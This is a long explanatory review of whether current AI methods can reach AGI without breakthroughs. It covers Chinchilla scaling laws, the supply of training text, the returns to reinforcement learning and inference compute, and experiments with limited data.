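# Do Current AI Methods Need a Breakthrough to Reach AGI? Data Efficiency, Natural Data and Hardware as Possible Limits

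## What a ceiling would mean, and which breakthroughs might be needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Today's most capable systems grew out of large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text and code and, increasingly, images and sound. Since 2020, most of their progress has come from applying a few methods at growing scale. Researchers disagree about whether those methods will lead to AGI or stall before it. Those who expect a stall usually say AGI also requires the ability to learn from very little data, training on records of the physical world, or a different kind of computer hardware.

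### How developers make and use a model

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a 2017 design that calculates which parts of the input matter most for each prediction.

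Training begins with pretraining. Software cuts text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the network predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This happens trillions of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

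In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), developers set the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or code that must pass a test. The model generates intermediate steps and then an answer. If the answer is right, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make similar steps more likely. In 2024 this stage used a tiny fraction of training compute. It now uses more than half, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence by a careers non-profit. Developers can also train the next model on the correct solutions, which are a form of synthetic data.

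After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but its inference compute, the computation it spends on each task, can still vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the value of inference compute with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, while one with room for intermediate steps considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. At the high end, 80,000 Hours estimates that the systems that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics used the equivalent of about a thousand years of human thought. Developers also connect models to tools, memory and a web browser, creating agents that can carry out long chains of actions.

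Because the model's parameters are fixed, a user's correction on Monday does not change the model. The correction can affect its answers on Tuesday only if software stores it as text and supplies it again.

### Why forecasters use several milestones

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, and the AI researcher Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). There has never been one agreed test for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind researchers define it as reaching the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten domains taken from research on human intelligence. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory storage a particular weakness. Both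 models are now well behind the frontier, but the more lasting point is that different abilities improve at different rates.

The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap reflects a real difference between the targets, since automating work requires deployment as well as ability, and part comes from the wording of the questions.

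Many forecasters therefore use a series of narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for instance, has milestones ranging from an Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, to superintelligence. Separate milestones are useful because a limit can hold back one but not another. A shortage of robot data would hold back the automation of plumbing but might not affect programming.

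### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who predict a ceiling for current methods may have any of three situations in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

A *capability ceiling* means that performance stops rising, whatever developers spend. A system's design could cause one by ruling out some solutions. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fixed limit on how much text a model can take in at once, which extra compute can't overcome. It is easy to announce a ceiling too early, because progress can level off in one training stage while AI as a whole keeps improving. *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, from the Centre for Future Generations, made this point when returns to pretraining seemed to be fading. The choice of measure matters too, because a small gain in accuracy per step can make an agent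 much more useful on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 82% of the time.

A *cost ceiling* means that performance keeps rising but each step costs too much. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a post from late 2024, cites a chart of the returns to longer inference in which equal performance gains required exponentially more spending. If the first step costs $1, the next might cost $10 and the one after $100. The post compares this with fusion reactors, which engineers can build but nobody can yet run at a profit. But the comparison holds only for a given year, because prices fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, falling prices offset a tenfold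 cost increase in about 20 months. A cost ceiling therefore only delays a result, unless the cost of each step starts to rise faster or prices stop falling.

An *input ceiling* means that current methods run short of text, chips, electricity or money. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of good public text may run out between 2026 and 2032. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. 80,000 Hours argues that after one more doubling, growth would therefore depend on how fast TSMC builds factories.

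If one input runs short, progress can slow without stopping. Genewein and colleagues break the yearly growth of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) into three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors stayed the same, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. They might not stay the same, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

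### Necessary, or merely helpful

A breakthrough is *necessary* for AGI if current methods, with their ordinary improvements, would never reach it at an affordable cost. It is *helpful* if it would bring AGI sooner than those methods would alone. Evidence that people learn faster than machines directly supports the claim that a breakthrough would be helpful, but showing that one is necessary also requires an argument that more data and compute cannot make up the difference.

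One possible breakthrough is continual learning, the ability of a system to keep and build on what it learns after deployment. Some writers hold that AI cannot do most jobs without it, because much of a job consists of context that people pick up over months. 80,000 Hours reports that view along with the reply that more pretraining, combined with room for much longer inputs, might be enough. If so, continual learning would be helpful but not necessary.

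The two dates are also linked. Current AI systems already assist with AI research, so progress on the old methods may bring the breakthrough forward. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view that current systems lack the creativity to invent their own successors and that the missing ideas must come from people.

Advances in AI also differ in size. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver of progress every one or two years, and something as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer about once a decade. Genewein and colleagues call additions to current methods *evolutions* and replacements, such as entirely new architectures or training procedures, *paradigm shifts*. They report a relatively broad consensus that current methods will not reach AGI as they stand, and they expect some evolutions to be necessary. Their list of evolutions includes continual learning.

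Part of the dispute is therefore about labels. Two researchers can agree that AGI requires continual learning but disagree about whether that counts as a breakthrough, because one expects the large research community already working on it to succeed and the other expects it to require a rethink. Similarly, many people called RL on checkable problems a new paradigm in 2024, though it left the transformer, pretraining and the chips in place. It is more useful to ask how much of the existing methods and hardware a proposed advance would replace, since replacing them takes longer than building on them and is much harder to forecast.

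### The three candidates

**Better zero-shot and few-shot learning** means doing a new task with no examples, or with only a handful. Driving is the standard example. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says its writer needed 50 supervised hours behind the wheel to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's driverless system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a teenager arrives at the first lesson with years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, on top of whatever evolution supplied.

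**Learning from natural data** means training on video, sound, sensor readings and robot experience instead of text. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example of an object on a table. Anyone can see that the object moves when you push the table, but LeCun doubted that any text explained this or that a model trained on text would ever learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered it easily. Text therefore contains more information about physics than LeCun expected, although a model that can describe a push can't necessarily perform one. Developers also can't train a model on video in the same way as on text. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but a video has far too many possible next frames to list. To predict what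 a car will do at a red light, a system has to ignore most of the pixels and represent the car, the road and the traffic rule.

**New hardware** means processors that work differently from present chips, or much better links between processors. Genewein and colleagues note that in large data centres, moving data between memory and processors, or from chip to chip, can take more time than the arithmetic. Better hardware would relax the cost and input ceilings, and it might make some learning methods practical that are now too expensive to try, but it would not by itself give a model a new way to learn.

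Zero-shot ability is easy to confuse with *sample efficiency*. Zero-shot ability means doing a task without examples in the request, while sample efficiency depends on how much data a model needed, over the whole of training, to reach a given level of skill. A current model can write a poem in the style of the English Romantics without being shown an example, but its training set contained a great deal of Romantic poetry, and it may have needed thousands of times more text than a human poet ever read. A model can therefore seem to learn quickly across a wide range of tasks because its training already covered similar ones. The difference shows only on tasks unlike any in the training data. For AGI, the practical issue is how many such tasks there are. If training can cover nearly everything people do for a living, low sample efficiency only makes training more expensive, but it is an obstacle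 to AGI if jobs keep producing situations that nobody has recorded.

### Where these stand among other proposed limits

*From AGI to ASI* contains one of the fullest lists of things that could slow AI down. It names seven frictions that might hold back progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Genewein and colleagues define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain. They see four routes from AGI to ASI, which can run in parallel: more scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI.

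| Friction | The worry | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good training data does not grow fast enough | Synthetic data, simulation and RL; methods that learn from less |
| Economic and resource demands | Money, chips, energy and sites cannot keep pace | Revenue from AI; more efficient chips and algorithms; construction |
| Neural paradigm is insufficient | Large pretrained networks cannot reach AGI, even with later training stages and tools | Further research, with help from AI systems short of AGI |
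| Research gets harder | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers that make research more productive |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw data | Learning by interaction; large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation problem | No scalable test measures general ability above the human level | Automated and AI-assisted evaluation |
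| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits on development | Commercial pressure and international rivalry |

Genewein and colleagues drew up their list to describe progress beyond AGI, so not all of it necessarily applies to reaching AGI. The first three frictions clearly do apply earlier, and the third is about failing to reach AGI at all. The abstraction barrier is more speculative. They illustrate it with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could derive general relativity. Nobody has run the experiment at that scale, and a person given the same texts would not derive general relativity alone either.

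The three candidate breakthroughs address about half of the barriers on this list. Sample-efficient learning would ease the data wall. Natural data would add to the supply and most directly address the abstraction barrier. New hardware would address the resource demands. None of them would prevent a deliberate slowdown, and none directly addresses the growing difficulty of research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that if AI could do the research, growth in effective compute would supply an 18-fold increase in a little over a year.

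A similar evaluation problem arises below the human level, and 80,000 Hours bases its strongest case against AGI by 2030 on it. RL works best where a program can check the answer quickly. Much professional work is vague, takes months and has no answer key. Greater sample efficiency would help indirectly, because slow and expensive feedback on each trial would be practical if a system needed only ten trials to learn.

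### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

No single method can settle all of these questions. Curves fitted to past training runs show how fast returns diminish within the range developers have tried, but they provide little evidence about what happens outside it. Experiments that deliberately limit training data measure sample efficiency directly, though usually on small models. Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles and games are meant to distinguish real learning from broad coverage in the training data, but they lose their value once developers train on similar material. Studies of robots and video models can show whether natural data adds abilities that text does not. Engineering estimates of the supply of chips, power and text are the best guide to how far those inputs can grow.

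The record of recent models is a check on all of these because it lets readers compare earlier predictions of limits with what happened. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They would judge those runs by performance on problems unlike anything in the training data, rather than by benchmark scores, which both sides expect to rise. Expert opinion draws on unpublished knowledge from laboratories, but many of the experts have a stake in the answer. Forecasting models estimate dates from assumptions about compute, algorithms and breakthroughs, so their accuracy depends on those assumptions.

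## What fitted curves say about diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its parameters, data or compute. Researchers fit one to many small training runs and use it to predict the result of a large one. Scaling laws also allow the most exact argument that current methods have a limit, because anyone can use them to calculate how much ten times more data, or a model of unlimited size, would reduce error.

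### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the final loss of each. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 1.97.

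The formula is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs.

- E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "She opened the" can continue in many ways.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
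- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text in training.

The exponents α and β determine how quickly the last two terms shrink. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, with A = 406.4, B = 410.7 and E = 1.69. At those values, ten times as many parameters divide the size term by about 2.2, and ten times as many tokens divide the data term by about 1.9. Each further tenfold increase divides what is left of a term by the same factor, so it removes less than the one before. The loss keeps falling towards E without reaching it. A curve of this shape therefore describes a limit set by cost, because further improvement is always possible but increasingly expensive.

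Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where a 1% increase in model size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Because α and β are close to each other, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the general rule that the best number of tokens per parameter scales as compute raised to the power (α−β)/(α+β), which is close to zero when α and β are nearly equal.

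Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule against Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and the formula was named after it.

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had distorted the predictions. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants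 implied about 70.

With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's size term is 0.081, its data term is 0.075, and its total loss is 1.974. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which together require a hundred times the compute, would lower the loss to 1.886. The typical probability of the correct token would rise from about 14% to about 15%, compared with about 16% for a perfect predictor. How much such small gains matter in practice depends on what a model has to learn to gain the last percentage point.

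### What an infinitely large model would save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the formula to argue that scaling cannot make models as sample-efficient as humans. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, or roughly 50,000 to a million times as much.

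The formula limits how much increasing a model's size can help. This weakens the common reply that larger models need less data and that the brain is simply a very large model. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion parameters.

1. Start with a compute-optimal model, for which αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The size term is then β/α times the data term.
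2. The two terms together are therefore (1 + β/α) times the data term.
3. Make the model infinitely large. The size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to fill the space it leaves without changing the loss.
4. The data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α. Because that term depends on D^β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is 8.5, which the essay rounds to about 10. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it is 7.1.

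Models of finite size save less data. Under the corrected constants, a model ten times Chinchilla's size would need 3.6 times less text to reach Chinchilla's loss, and one a hundred times its size would need 5.5 times less. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of a frontier model. That difference in size would cut the need for data about fourfold, but the gap to explain is at least 50,000-fold.

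*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives size a larger role. It argues that because a human lifetime limits how much data a brain can receive, evolution produced a system with an enormous N and a tiny D, far from the compute-optimal balance. This may well describe the brain correctly, but on the Chinchilla formula it accounts for only a small part of the difference. The post's other explanations have to account for most of it: abilities that people bring to a task from evolution and earlier life, learning from imagined experience, and the data that a word count leaves out. The post estimates that what a child sees, hears and touches, measured in tokens, matches or exceeds the largest training sets. Dwarkesh puts this sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood and points out that people born blind or deaf are just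 as intelligent despite missing much of it.

### How much depends on the formula

The result might hold only for one set of constants. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) provide others in *Skaling*, where they fitted the Chinchilla formula to two newer sets of runs, a public collection called Farseer and a set they trained at Meta. They also fitted their own formula, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power so that each affects the value of the other. The derivation above works for both formulas, since the extra power changes neither the best balance between size and data nor the condition for equal loss.

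| Fit | α | β | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.1 times |
| Chinchilla formula, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Chinchilla formula, Meta runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8 times |
| Videau and colleagues' formula, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues' formula, Meta runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

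The saving varies about fivefold across these fits but never comes near a thousandfold. When the two exponents are equal, the saving is 2^(1/β), so a thousandfold saving would require an exponent of about 0.1, well below any of the fitted values. The essay is therefore right that other constants would not change the conclusion.

The choice of starting model matters more. The derivation assumes a compute-optimal model, but developers often train smaller models on extra text because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has trained on ten times the optimal amount of text for its size, then under the corrected constants, infinite size would cut its need for data by a factor of about 29, which is still far short of the gap.

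A more basic difficulty is that the derivation considers an infinitely large model, and nobody has trained anything close to one. The formula is least reliable when model size and data are badly out of balance, as they are in that case. Videau and colleagues found that its errors were small in the middle of the range and grew towards the corners. When they used it to predict the loss of larger runs outside the Meta set, its average error was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for their own formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widens.

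At least one of the formula's known errors makes it overestimate how well large models perform. The formula predicts that extra parameters always help, but a very large network trained on little data can overfit, meaning it memorises its examples instead of learning the general pattern. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and found that with 60,000 images the best size was around 250,000 parameters. Above that size, the lowest error the network could reach went up. They added a term for overfitting to the formula, which then predicts that an infinitely large model trained on a fixed amount of data does no better than guessing. Better training methods can reduce overfitting, so the best size for a given dataset also depends on how the network is trained.

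The constants also describe a particular architecture, dataset and training method. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares three training recipes and finds that their loss falls with data at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. The recipes differ in the numerator of the data term. If two recipes have the same exponent and floor, the one with the smaller numerator needs less data by the same factor at every scale. That factor can be large because the exponent is small. At an exponent of 0.235, halving the numerator would cut the data needed about 19-fold, and reducing it to a fifth would cut the data about a thousandfold. We can't tell from this arithmetic how hard it would be to find such a recipe, but it does show that the derived limit applies to gains from size and not to gains from better algorithms.

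The argument also holds people and models to different standards. It compares the amount of language a person needs to become competent with the amount of text a model needs to reach a given average loss across the whole internet. A person with 200 million tokens of experience knows almost nothing about most of what is on the internet and would predict much of it badly. Loss also gives an unimportant choice between synonyms the same weight as the token that decides whether a proof is correct, so two models with nearly the same loss can differ a good deal in ability.

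For the same reason, the constant E is poor evidence of a ceiling on ability. It is a property of the text, and researchers can't yet measure it well. On the Meta runs, Videau and colleagues estimated it at 1.75 with the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 with their own. On the Farseer runs, their estimate was close to zero, which they do not take literally. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a true floor from a term that is still slowly shrinking.

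The derivation therefore makes a good case that larger transformers alone will not learn as efficiently as people, but it does not show that AGI requires that efficiency. Dwarkesh accepts that inefficient training can still be worthwhile for widely used skills, since a developer trains a model once and then runs it in billions of sessions.

### Whether the text will run out

If making a model larger can't make up for much missing data, the supply of data matters more. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimal amount of training text grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this optimum with three methods, one of which gives 26.5 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 292 trillion for one with 10 trillion.

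*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) compares this growth in demand with the stock of public text written by people. It projects that training sets will match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than the compute-optimal amount. In a separate 2024 analysis, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. At three quarters of a word per token, 500 trillion words are about 670 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need a little under half of that, and one with 50 trillion would need more than all of it.

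Epoch AI's estimate of usable data spans a much wider range, the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. It accounts for the poor quality of much web text, repeated use of the good parts, and images, video and audio. The low end would support a training run of 6 × 10^28 FLOP and the high end one of 2 × 10^32. Epoch AI expected power and chips to allow about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by then, so data would be the tighter limit only near the bottom of the range.

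The essay puts the largest training sets in 2026 at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is close to the total stock of public text, and 2026 falls within the window in which Villalobos and colleagues projected that the stock would be used up. The figure isn't enough to show that public text has run out, because developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, which now include a great deal of synthetic data.

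Developers can also use the same text more than once, although the Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token only once. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the first repeat helps almost as much as new text, the next helps somewhat less, and eventually further repeats add almost nothing. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts the useful limit of simple repetition at around four passes, which would make 400 trillion tokens roughly equivalent to 1.6 quadrillion.

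With the corrected constants, the formula's data term is about 0.009 for 500 trillion tokens, down from 0.075 for Chinchilla. This extrapolates to about a thousand times more data than Hoffmann and colleagues used, so it is only a rough guide, but it implies that another web's worth of ordinary text would barely change the average loss. The more serious shortage is probably of records that hardly exist on the web, such as how an experienced lawyer works through a merger over several months. Dwarkesh describes an industry with billions of dollars in yearly revenue, in which companies hire hundreds of specialists per skill to write such examples.

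### What RL and inference compute buy

Besides pretraining, developers can use compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and inference, which have their own curves. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plotted the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each over about a hundredfold range.

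A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take roughly a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, fits this estimate: the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. As a rule of thumb, ten times more RL compute raised the score as much as three times more inference compute.

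Comparing RL with pretraining requires a further, less certain assumption. Using AI systems that play board games, Andy Jones estimated in 2021 that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than its predecessor. If Jones's ratio holds for language models, matching the gain from one model to the next would take about 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more RL compute.

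RL gives such poor returns partly because it provides so little information. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before getting any feedback, and that feedback is only whether the answer was right.

RL was still an excellent investment at first, because developers started from almost nothing. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached that point. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not quite reached it by October 2025, but 80,000 Hours' more recent figure, that RL uses over half of training compute, implies that developers can no longer scale up RL cheaply.

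Inference has a different drawback, because a developer pays for it every time someone uses the model but pays for training only once. Most of the improvement from an ordinary model to an early reasoning model came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive. A developer can afford that for a difficult proof, but not for every email the model writes.

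These figures are good evidence that each further gain takes more compute, but weak evidence that the gains will stop. They come from a few charts, some without numbers on the compute axis, and from one competition in which no model can score above 100%. They also depend on the algorithms and practice problems staying the same, though developers change both with each generation. 80,000 Hours reports that AI systems have since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so the scores in these charts were not the limit of what RL and long inference could do.

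*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports controlled experiments with RL on mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same number of examples, and a curve fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted how efficiently the 72-billion model would learn. Above 32 billion, the advantage of extra size grew much more slowly. Larger models therefore seem to be more sample-efficient in RL, as they are in pretraining, again with diminishing returns, although the models tested were far smaller than frontier models.

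### Whether RL creates abilities or draws them out

If RL can only bring out what a model has already learned in pretraining, the limits of pretraining also limit RL. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested that premise by giving models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, models trained with RL did better than the same models before RL (the base models). With hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models produce good solutions more often without teaching them new ones.

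Two replies came the same year. Wen and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the models trained with RL outperformed their base models. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with RL for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. So the original result probably holds for short RL training on familiar kinds of problem, but it is not a general law.

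As Dwarkesh points out, a model can learn from RL only if it occasionally succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Developers therefore start with examples written by human experts, which make a first success more likely.

But on long tasks, it is hard to distinguish drawing out an ability from creating one. A base model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but users gain something they could not get before. Developers can then train the new model on harder tasks, where it will now succeed often enough to learn. How far this process can go depends more on the supply of tasks whose answers a program can check than on the base model.

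### Ceilings on particular tests

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of loss by studying test scores directly. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others, using six benchmarks and models released from 2022 to 2026. Most were publicly downloadable models that developers had refined with RL or other training after pretraining. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises with compute and eventually levels off.

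They tested whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to one period's models and checking them against the next period's. The results below are for 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some early improvement |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
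| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models that scored above the old curve was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. A year or so of better training methods therefore hardly raised the best score available at a given amount of pretraining compute on these benchmarks, but in mathematics that score kept rising.

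The contrast is even clearer when model size is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period their data covers. It rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A small model can apparently learn to reason through competition problems but lacks the capacity to store such a wide range of facts. Before any further training, base models also scored close to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. This fits the view that RL adds little knowledge but greatly improves reasoning, though single-attempt scores can't establish whether the base models already had that reasoning ability.

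Rising mathematics scores could also come from test problems leaking into the training data. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on the 2025 AIME with scores on an older mathematics test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The study counts only pretraining compute, so score gains from heavy spending on RL seem to require no extra compute. That may explain much of the movement in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The S-shaped curve also levels off by design, and no benchmark score can exceed 100%, however capable the model. The 52% on MMLU-Pro is well below that maximum, but larger models score higher on the same test. It is therefore a limit on what fits into 13 billion parameters and doesn't show how far the method can go.

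## Training experiments with limited data

A person hears and reads roughly 200 million words by adulthood, and frontier models train on at least 50,000 times as much language. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a lower estimate for children of 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 36 million to 126 million by the age of 18, but the difference matters little when the gap is so large. A more serious objection to this comparison is that people may also learn from sources other than language.

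### What the comparison leaves out

Evolution is one such source. If natural selection acted as pretraining, a newborn's brain is closer to a trained model than to a blank one, and it is unfair to count only what the child hears after birth. Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small for this. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 5 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. Evolution more likely supplied good settings and loss functions (the rules that determine what counts as an error), and each brain then learned its own connections.

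This is a good reply to the claim that people are born with the equivalent of trillions of tokens of knowledge. But evolution may still have searched for a very long time to find an efficient way to learn. If so, that method can be described fairly briefly, because it fits in the genome, and researchers may be able to find something like it. Nobody can infer from the genome's size how long that would take.

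Dwarkesh also points to skills that people learn late. An educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to pick up another programming language, but a model that has finished pretraining still needs large numbers of expert examples and practice tasks for each new skill. In one common form of RL, the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. If pretraining only made up for what evolution had already given people, the gap between models and people in learning these later skills should be much smaller.

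The senses are the other source of data. Dwarkesh's estimates of how much they provide differ about a thousandfold from those in *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, because there is no agreed way to convert experience into tokens. Over 18 years of waking life, 100 billion tokens (within Dwarkesh's range) works out to about 260 a second, and 100 trillion (the size of a very large training set) to about 260,000 a second.

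Dwarkesh replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. This shows that no single sense is essential, but not that a child could do without all of them, because a blind child still hears and touches things. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That is doubtful, since signing is also language and a deaf child in a signing family may get as much language as a hearing child.

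### Repeating the same text

Controlled experiments avoid these difficulties because they have a narrower aim. They measure how much more a better training method can get out of a fixed amount of text. The simplest method is to train on the same text more than once. Until recently, most large language models trained for only one epoch, or one pass through the dataset.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each. The first model made a single pass through its data, while the second made four passes through a set of 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

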